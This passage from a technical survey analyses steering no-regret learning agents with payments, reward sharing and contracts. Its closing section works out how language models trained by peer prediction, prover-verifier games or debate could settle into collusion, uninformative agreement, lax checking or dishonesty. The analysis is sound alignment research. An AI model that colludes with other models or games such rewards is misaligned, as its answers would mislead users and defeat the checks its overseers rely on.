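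With a payment of 0.75 for playing B, the agent is almost indifferent, so the test may be inconclusive. With 0.25, A is still clearly better, and the agent plays B in less than a quarter of the rounds. Allowing for regret, the mediator can conclude that A's advantage over B is at least 0.17. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one always gives a conclusive result, and the range of possible values shrinks by at least a sixth each time. With several agents, the mediator keeps the others' actions fixed by paying each of them 2 to play a particular action, which outweighs any difference between rewards that lie between 0 and 1.

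This is much faster than the 2025 method, at least by the proven bounds. For two agents with two actions each, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 33,000$/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to 32$/\varepsilon^2$. The tests also extend to sequential games, though situations that agents rarely reach take much longer to learn about. If the least likely relevant situation becomes ten times rarer, the bound on rounds grows a hundredfold.

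Yorulmaz and Başar combine these tests with steering to answer the question that *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* left open. Their mediator sees only the path played and doesn't know the agents' rewards, but it still steers them to the equilibrium that is best for its own objective. With high probability, the distance from the target falls like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. These rates match those for a known game and a known target, but the agents must have low regret within each signal, whereas the earlier theorem requires it only over the whole run. The result also covers a narrower class of targets, extensive-form correlated equilibria, in which agents receive each recommendation only when they reach the situation it applies to.

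#### Large populations

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies mean-field games, which model very large populations of interchangeable agents, such as drivers in a city. Each agent's reward depends on what the population as a whole does. The mediator knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions change the state. After each round, it sees the distribution of behaviour in the population and the path of one randomly chosen agent. It must first pay the agents to explore so that it can learn about the game, then steer them to the behaviour it values most.

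Because the mediator keeps changing its payments, Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have no adaptive regret, which means low regret over every interval of rounds and not just from the start. Otherwise, an agent that did well early could ignore later payments and still have low regret overall. Under this assumption, the average shortfall from the best behaviour goes to zero, and so does the average payment if the agents have no rewards of their own. If they do, the mediator's total cost is compared with that of a baseline that offsets the differences in those rewards to make the target an equilibrium, which can require payments in every round. The mediator's cost exceeds the baseline's by an amount that becomes negligible per round.

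### Targets that need permanent payments

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, prove that vanishing payments are sometimes not enough to steer players, even when combined with information about the state of the world. This is compatible with the positive results for matrix games because the targets differ. Zhang and colleagues steer agents to an equilibrium, whereas Yorulmaz and colleagues let the mediator target any joint action.

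Their game has two agents who each decide whether to invest without knowing whether times are good or bad. Suppose an agent earns 0 if it doesn't invest and 0.2 if it alone invests. If both invest, each earns 0.4 in good times and −0.8 in bad times, which are equally likely. Both investing then earns each agent −0.2 on average, so either would gain 0.2 by not investing. If the mediator wants both to invest, it has to pay each of them at least 0.2 per round for as long as they keep learning. Revealing information about whether times are good or bad wouldn't remove the need for these payments, because each agent's earnings when both invest would still average −0.2 across everything the mediator might reveal.

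If the mediator pays enough in every round to make investing dominant, the share of rounds off target falls like $T^{-1/2}$. Yorulmaz and colleagues also tried to speed up learning by giving agents better starting strategies. In simulations with 50 runs per setting, these agents approached the target faster than agents with random starting strategies. But the simulations don't test whether permanent payments are necessary, because the chosen rewards made investing the better choice on average even without payments.

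Permanent payments can still be worthwhile. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* assumes that the mediator maximises its own benefit minus its payments, so it keeps paying if the payments bring in more than they cost. In the original prisoner's dilemma, paying each agent 2 for cooperating is just enough to make (C, C) an equilibrium, and any further bonus makes it strict. A mediator that values mutual cooperation at 6 per round and every other outcome at 0 would therefore gain nearly 2 per round by paying both agents forever. The paper proves that a mediator that initially knows nothing about the agents' rewards can get within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the best average benefit that any equilibrium with payments allows. Even a mediator that knows the whole game can't guarantee itself more than order $T^{-1/2}$ above that best value.

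## Experiments in which designed rewards were tested on trained agents

Most experiments with designed rewards concern social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would receive more reward if everyone cooperated. The designer wants cooperation, and researchers have tried to produce it by having agents share their rewards, by giving them extra rewards, and by letting them agree to contracts or learn to reward each other.

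### Sharing rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, look for the smallest amount of sharing that makes cooperation dominant in a matrix game. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent either defects, which earns it 1, or cooperates, which gives its partner 3. After sharing, defecting is worth $s$ to the agent and cooperating is worth $3(1-s)$, whatever the partner does. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

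$$3(1-s) - s = 3 - 4s.$$

Cooperation is strictly dominant if $s$ is below 3/4, a limit that Willis and colleagues call the game's self-interest level. At exactly 3/4 both actions always earn the same, so the rewards don't favor learning either one. A designer who wants a margin of 0.2 has to lower $s$ to 0.7.

Larger groups have to share more. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally among the other $n-1$ agents, each agent can keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of its reward, which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/3 for seven. The structure of the game can let agents keep more. If three agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only its neighbour, the limit is still 3/5 with equal sharing, but it rises to 3/4 if each agent shares only with the one that can help it.

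#### What trained agents needed

In a larger environment no single action counts as cooperating, so a designer can't read the limit off a table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents instead. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain in a patch and never grow back once a patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Each agent learned with PPO and had its own network. The researchers ran the procedure five times per game:

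1. They trained the agents in gradually larger groups, with each agent keeping all of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four did well, but groups of five to seven ate everything.
2. They then lowered $s$ in nine stages, from 0.77 to 1/7, and trained for 9,000 episodes at each stage. At 1/7, every agent receives an equal share of the total.
3. They took the largest $s$ at which the total reward was not significantly below the best they had measured.

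The table gives the average total reward near the limit, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, all five runs had recovered by $s = 0.29$, so Willis and colleagues put the limit between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29. They counted a drop as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would move the estimate up one step.

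These figures are close to the 1/3 that the seven-agent prisoner's dilemma predicts, but the match is weak evidence for the formula. The prediction assumes that cooperating gives the others three times what the cooperator loses, and the ratio in the apple games could be quite different. A better comparison would start from the trained policies. Willis and colleagues took one selfish and one cooperative policy for each game and measured what each earned with every possible number of cooperators. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more by using the selfish policy. Such measurements define a matrix game with two actions, from which one could calculate a limit to compare with the trained result.

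The estimate also depends on what the agents have learned beforehand. Agents that had trained alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the limit, although they took longer. In the main experiment, the agents had already learned to overuse the resource and had to unlearn this. The estimated limit is therefore the level of sharing at which agents give up established selfish behaviour, and cooperation may already be an equilibrium with less sharing.

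In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, an experimenter could mistake a failure to learn for a dilemma. Five agents eat mushrooms, and each mushroom eaten makes more of its colour grow. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2 split among all the agents. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Each would have earned more by eating green ones, because the others would later have eaten the extra green mushrooms that grew. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups did learn to eat green mushrooms, and making them share their rewards brought no further improvement. Willis and colleagues say the red-eating agents converged to an equilibrium, but that is wrong if a single agent could have gained by switching.

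### Paying just enough, and a little more

In Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an outsider called the principal pays the agents, much like the mediator in the steering experiments. The principal is itself a learner, which has to find out what behaviour to ask for and how little it can pay. The paper illustrates the problem with this prisoner's dilemma:

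| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The smallest payment that makes (C, C) an equilibrium is 1 to each agent when both cooperate. The equilibrium is weak, because an agent gets 4 at (C, C) and would also get 4 by defecting alone. Defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating when the partner defects, so D is weakly dominant. Ivanov and colleagues warn that learners may end up at (D, D). This is the example game with $d = 0$ and a positive $b$, where even agents that start close to (C, C) drift away from it.

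To make C dominant, the principal also promises 2 to an agent that cooperates alone:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

C is now dominant only in the sense that it always ties with D. Whichever action an agent chooses, it gets 4 if its partner cooperates and 2 if its partner defects, so its expected reward gives it no reason to prefer C over D. Adding 0.1 to every payment for cooperating would make C strictly dominant by 0.1. Ivanov and colleagues call such extra payments nudging.

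They also calculate how large a nudge must be. If the principal's estimate of each action's value to an agent may be off by up to $E$, the estimated difference between two actions may be off by up to $2E$, so a margin of $2E$ guarantees that the agent will prefer the intended action. The nudge costs more if the principal sees only the outcome of an action. Suppose effort produces a good outcome 90% of the time and laziness produces one 10% of the time. Raising the payment for a good outcome by 0.125 widens the margin by only (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.125 = 0.1.

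#### The Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so the total reward is highest if each mostly leaves the other's coins alone. The principal recommends an action to each agent at every step and pays those that comply. It first learned its recommendations and payments in simulation. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch, using independent deep Q-learning, to see how they responded.

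On a 7-by-7 grid with 50 steps per episode, the new agents earned about as much in total as agents trained to maximise the total directly. The principal paid out just over 30% of the total reward, and the agents followed its recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. A simpler scheme that paid agents a fixed proportion of the total reward, and spent the same amount, did much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

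On the smaller grid (3 by 3, with 20 steps per episode), which should have been easier, the new agents fell short of the best total across five runs and did no better than under the fixed-proportion scheme. Ivanov and colleagues compared each agent's learned policy with the recommended one while holding its opponent's learned policy fixed. The learned policy earned 5% to 10% more, so the payments had not made compliance dominant. When the researchers raised the payments by 10% of the total reward, the agents reached the best total, the gain from ignoring recommendations almost vanished, and compliance rose from about 80% to about 90%.

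The principal estimated that the minimum payment was about 30% of the total reward, but the trained agents needed roughly a third more than that. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the gap to an approximation in the principal's training, which assumed that each agent would either follow every recommendation or ignore them all. Such errors matter because the payments are set to make following a recommendation exactly as rewarding as deviating, so a payment that is slightly too low anywhere makes deviating profitable. Adding a margin to the target would absorb small mistakes. It is unclear why the larger grid didn't need the nudge, and the researchers call that success surprising.

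The result was easier to check in a simpler problem with one agent. The agent makes ten decisions in a row, so the problem is a tree with 1,023 states, and the researchers could compute the agent's best response exactly. They generated three trees and trained the principal five times on each. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the principal came within about 2% of the best it could have earned, even without nudging, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states.

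### Contracts and payments between agents

Agents can also change each other's rewards without an outsider. In Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, one agent proposes a contract that transfers rewards between agents depending on their actions, and the others accept or refuse it. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, as in the reward-sharing example. A contract that transfers 1.5 from a defector to its partner then makes cooperation strictly dominant with a margin of 0.5.

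Signing the contract is a separate decision, and the intended equilibrium can be weak there, which a designer who checks only the game after signing would miss. Suppose two agents earn 1 each without a contract and 3 each with one. The proposer can demand 2 from its partner in return for the contract. The partner then earns 1 whether it signs or not, so it has no reason to learn to sign. If the proposer left the partner with 1.2, the proposer would earn 0.2 less and the partner would gain 0.2 by signing.

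According to Ivanov and colleagues, the 2022 paper shows that contracts chosen from a hand-designed set can ease several social dilemmas. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), describes tests in one-shot games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resource use. The fixed-proportion scheme that did badly in the Coin Game was a simplified version of this approach, so its failure is weak evidence about contracts that depend on particular actions.

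#### Learning what to pay

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let every agent learn how much reward to give the others for their actions. In the two-agent version of their Escape Room test, one agent has to pull a lever, for a reward of −1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Neither has an incentive to pull the lever, and agents that learn independently from their own rewards never earn anything. If one agent offers the other 2 for pulling it, the puller nets 1, which is strictly better than doing nothing, and the agent that made the offer nets 8.

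Simply adding "pay the other agent" to the list of available actions doesn't work well, according to Yang and colleagues. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Their method, called LIO, closes this gap:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other according to their current payment rules.
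2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its own rewards plus the payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer works out how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update, and how that change would have affected its own reward. It adjusts its payment rule accordingly, minus a penalty for the amount paid.

For the last step, let $\eta$ be the payer's payment rule, $\hat\theta$ the recipient's updated policy and $J$ the payer's own reward. The chain rule gives

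$$\nabla_\eta J = (\nabla_\eta \hat\theta)^{T}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta} J.$$

The first factor is how payments change the recipient, and the second is how the recipient's behaviour affects the payer. To calculate the first, a payer needs the recipient's learning rule or a model of it, which is much more information than the uncoupled learners in the earlier sections use.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best outcome in the Escape Room and a nearly optimal division of labour in a version of Clean Up. However, LIO isn't designed to produce any particular margin. Once the recipient almost always cooperates, a slightly larger incentive changes its behaviour very little, and the penalty for giving incentives pushes their size down. The agent giving them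 therefore tends towards the smallest incentive that works, which also leaves the smallest margin.

### Tolls and crowds

*Coordinating the Crowd* addresses a harder design problem, in which the designer knows what outcome it wants but not which rewards will produce it. The program tries one set of reward changes, trains simulated agents until their behaviour settles, and scores the result. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, to pick the most promising changes to try next. In the traffic experiment, agents route flows through a network of eight junctions and 13 roads based on part of London, and the target is an even flow over a chosen set of roads. After 150 trials, the program had found tolls on three roads that reduced congestion and clearly raised the agents' total reward.

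In the other main experiment, 2,000 agents choose locations, as taxi drivers do. They all prefer the same area but dislike crowding. The designer wants them to spread out in a target pattern, and measures success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target pattern and the actual one. When the agents chose a location once, the divergence, averaged over four runs, fell almost to zero. The method also worked when the target pattern changed over three time steps.

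The program scores the behaviour that learners actually reach, which avoids the need to assume they'll find a particular equilibrium. But if the same tolls allow several equilibria, real drivers whose starting habits differ from those of the simulated agents may settle on a different one.

The paper doesn't check whether the targets are strict, and a positive margin is impossible in most problems of this kind. Even if an agent has one best way to split its flow between two roads, the loss from moving some flow to the other road approaches zero as the amount moved shrinks. For these problems, a designer could instead measure how quickly the loss grows with the size of the deviation.

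### What the measurements leave out

The table compares how three of these studies judged success.

| Study | Learner | Runs | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinating the Crowd* | Actor-critic | 4 (2,000 agents) | Total reward in traffic; distance from the target pattern in the location game |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | PPO | 5 | Total reward compared with the best level of sharing |
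| Ivanov and colleagues | Deep Q-learning | 5 (small grid) | Total reward; learned policy compared with the recommended one |

Four or five runs can't show that a design is reliable. If all five runs reach the target, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because a method that works 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Ruling out a success rate below 95% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. Rawat adds that small implementation choices can decide whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges at all, and extra runs of the same code don't test the effect of those choices.

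Averages over so few runs can also hide differences between them. When agents in Commons Harvest kept 46% of their rewards, the average total was 208 and the standard deviation was 231. Since totals can't be negative, this spread suggests that some runs had recovered while others had collapsed. A designer needs to know how many runs ended in each state, which can't be determined from the average.

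Total reward is an indirect measure of whether agents have reached an equilibrium. It can level off because they have reached one, because they have failed to discover something better (as with the red mushrooms), or because they are leaving a weak target too slowly for anyone to notice. A high total doesn't show that they are at an equilibrium either, since cooperating agents may earn a lot together even when any one of them could gain by defecting. A benchmark taken from training may also be too low. In Commons Harvest, seven agents sharing all rewards equally earned less in total than a single agent had earned alone, so they would all have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way.

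None of these studies reports a margin for its trained agents, so they can't show how large a margin deep learners need. The nudge in the small Coin Game comes closest to a test of strictness, because one increase in payments turned a failure into a success. Repeating that experiment with several sizes of nudge, and enough runs at each, would show how the success rate depends on the margin.

### Testing a policy by training a best response

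A designer can test whether trained agents have reached an equilibrium by looking for a profitable deviation. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s long-run reward under the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of all the others. The most that agent $i$ could gain by changing its policy alone is

$$g_i = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi).$$

The policies form a Nash equilibrium if $g_i$ is zero for every agent. In small games one can calculate the maximum exactly, as Ivanov and colleagues did for their trees. In larger ones a learner has to search for it:

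1. Freeze the policies of all agents except one.
2. Train the remaining agent on the designed rewards, including any payments or transfers. Start some runs from its current policy and others from different policies.
3. Compare the best policy found with the original one over new episodes.
4. Repeat for each of the other agents, or for one agent per role if several have the same role.

This training is easier than the original because the other agents no longer change, and it takes a moderate amount of extra computation. In Commons Harvest, where all agents have the same role, it would add about one stage of training to the nine that Willis and colleagues used.

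Finding a gain proves that the policies are not an equilibrium, but the search can miss a gain, as it did with the guard in the capture game described earlier. Whether the search finds a gain can depend on the starting policy. A new agent trained from scratch among red-mushroom eaters would probably learn to eat red mushrooms too, for the same reason they did. Starting it from a policy that already eats green mushrooms would reveal the gain immediately.

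The comparison in step 3 also needs enough episodes. If agents succeed about half the time, detecting a gain of 0.05 requires a standard error of about 0.025 on the difference between the policies, which takes 800 episodes per policy.

#### Measuring the margin

If a best-response test finds no gain from deviating, the equilibrium could still be either strict or weak. To measure the margin, the designer can offer the remaining agent a small bonus $\delta$ each time it departs from the target action, and raise $\delta$ until the trained best response starts to deviate. Deviating benefits the agent only if $\delta$ is above the margin. In the two-state example with $w = 1$, the margin in the normal state is 0.1, so the agent should keep to the target at a bonus of 0.05 and play B in that state at a bonus of 0.15.

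The bonus also tests whether the search can find profitable deviations. If the agent doesn't deviate even when the bonus makes deviating obviously profitable, the training is too weak for the earlier result to mean much. As in the original training, some episodes should begin in rarely visited states.

One can test separately whether the target equilibrium attracts learners by slightly disturbing all the policies, resuming training and counting how often the agents return to it. Repeating this with increasingly large disturbances gives a rough picture of the basin of attraction.

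### Language models rewarded for honest answers

Ivanov and colleagues cite the spread of language-model agents as motivation, but their experiments, like the other studies above, used much smaller networks. Researchers have made several proposals to train language models on game-like rewards whose intended equilibrium is honest or checkable output. The equilibria of simple versions of these games show what could go wrong in training.

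#### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a model by comparing its answer with another model's, so the designer doesn't need to know the truth. Suppose two models answer questions for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and each model reaches the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other. The simplest design gives each a reward of 1 whenever they agree. If both report honestly, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always says "yes" agrees with an honest partner only half the time, and the other ways of misreporting do no better. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium with a margin of 0.18.

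However, if both models always say yes, they agree every time and each receives a reward of 1. This uninformative equilibrium is also strict, with a margin of 0.5, and it gives a higher reward than honesty. If the models choose only between honesty and always saying yes, and both start with the same probability of being honest, they learn honesty only if that probability is above 74%. The optimistic learners described earlier, which pursue the highest reward they have seen, would learn to always say yes.

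A common remedy is to subtract 1 whenever one model's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Honest models then earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18, and models that always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0. Always saying yes remains an equilibrium but becomes a weak one, because every strategy earns 0 against a partner that always says yes.

Collusion can still earn models a higher reward than honesty. If both models answer according to an irrelevant feature that splits the questions evenly, such as whether the word count is even, their answers always match on the same question and match half the time on different ones. Each model earns 0.5, nearly three times the honest reward, and if only one switches to honesty, it earns nothing. Models trained on similar text may well pick up the same irrelevant features. The same problem arises in peer elicitation games, in which several models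 judge another model's answers and are scored against each other.

#### Provers, verifiers and debaters

In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a verifier model, usually weaker, decides whether to accept them. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts, and the verifier earns one for judging correctly. In the intended equilibrium, the prover writes correct solutions that are easy to check, and the verifier checks them.

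If every solution is correct at this target, a verifier that accepts everything is right as often as one that checks. The verifier's incentive to check therefore disappears once the prover behaves well, like the incentive of the agents that stopped short of a weak target. If the verifier stops checking, the prover has no incentive to stay correct. The designer can restore the verifier's incentive by making sure that some solutions are always wrong, for example by training a second prover to get wrong answers accepted. If 10% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.1 lower on average than one that checks perfectly.

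In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and one wins what the other loses. This rules out collusion, because they can't both gain from it. Suppose each debater chooses whether to defend the true answer or a false one. If they choose the same answer, they tie, and if they choose differently, the true answer wins with probability $q$. With rewards of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, defending the true answer earns $2q - 1$ more than defending the false one, whatever the opponent does.

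If the judge's skill is $q = 0.6$, honesty is strictly dominant with a margin of 0.2, and no-regret learners will reach it from any starting point. If $q = 0.45$, dishonesty is strictly dominant, and they will reach that just as reliably. The judge's skill therefore determines which behaviour is the equilibrium, and scaling up the rewards can't change that.

A best-response test would detect a verifier that has stopped checking while some solutions are still wrong. But it would not detect collusion between answerers or dishonesty by debaters facing a poor judge, because both are equilibria of the designed rewards. To find them, the designer has to check the models' answers on questions whose correct answers are already known.
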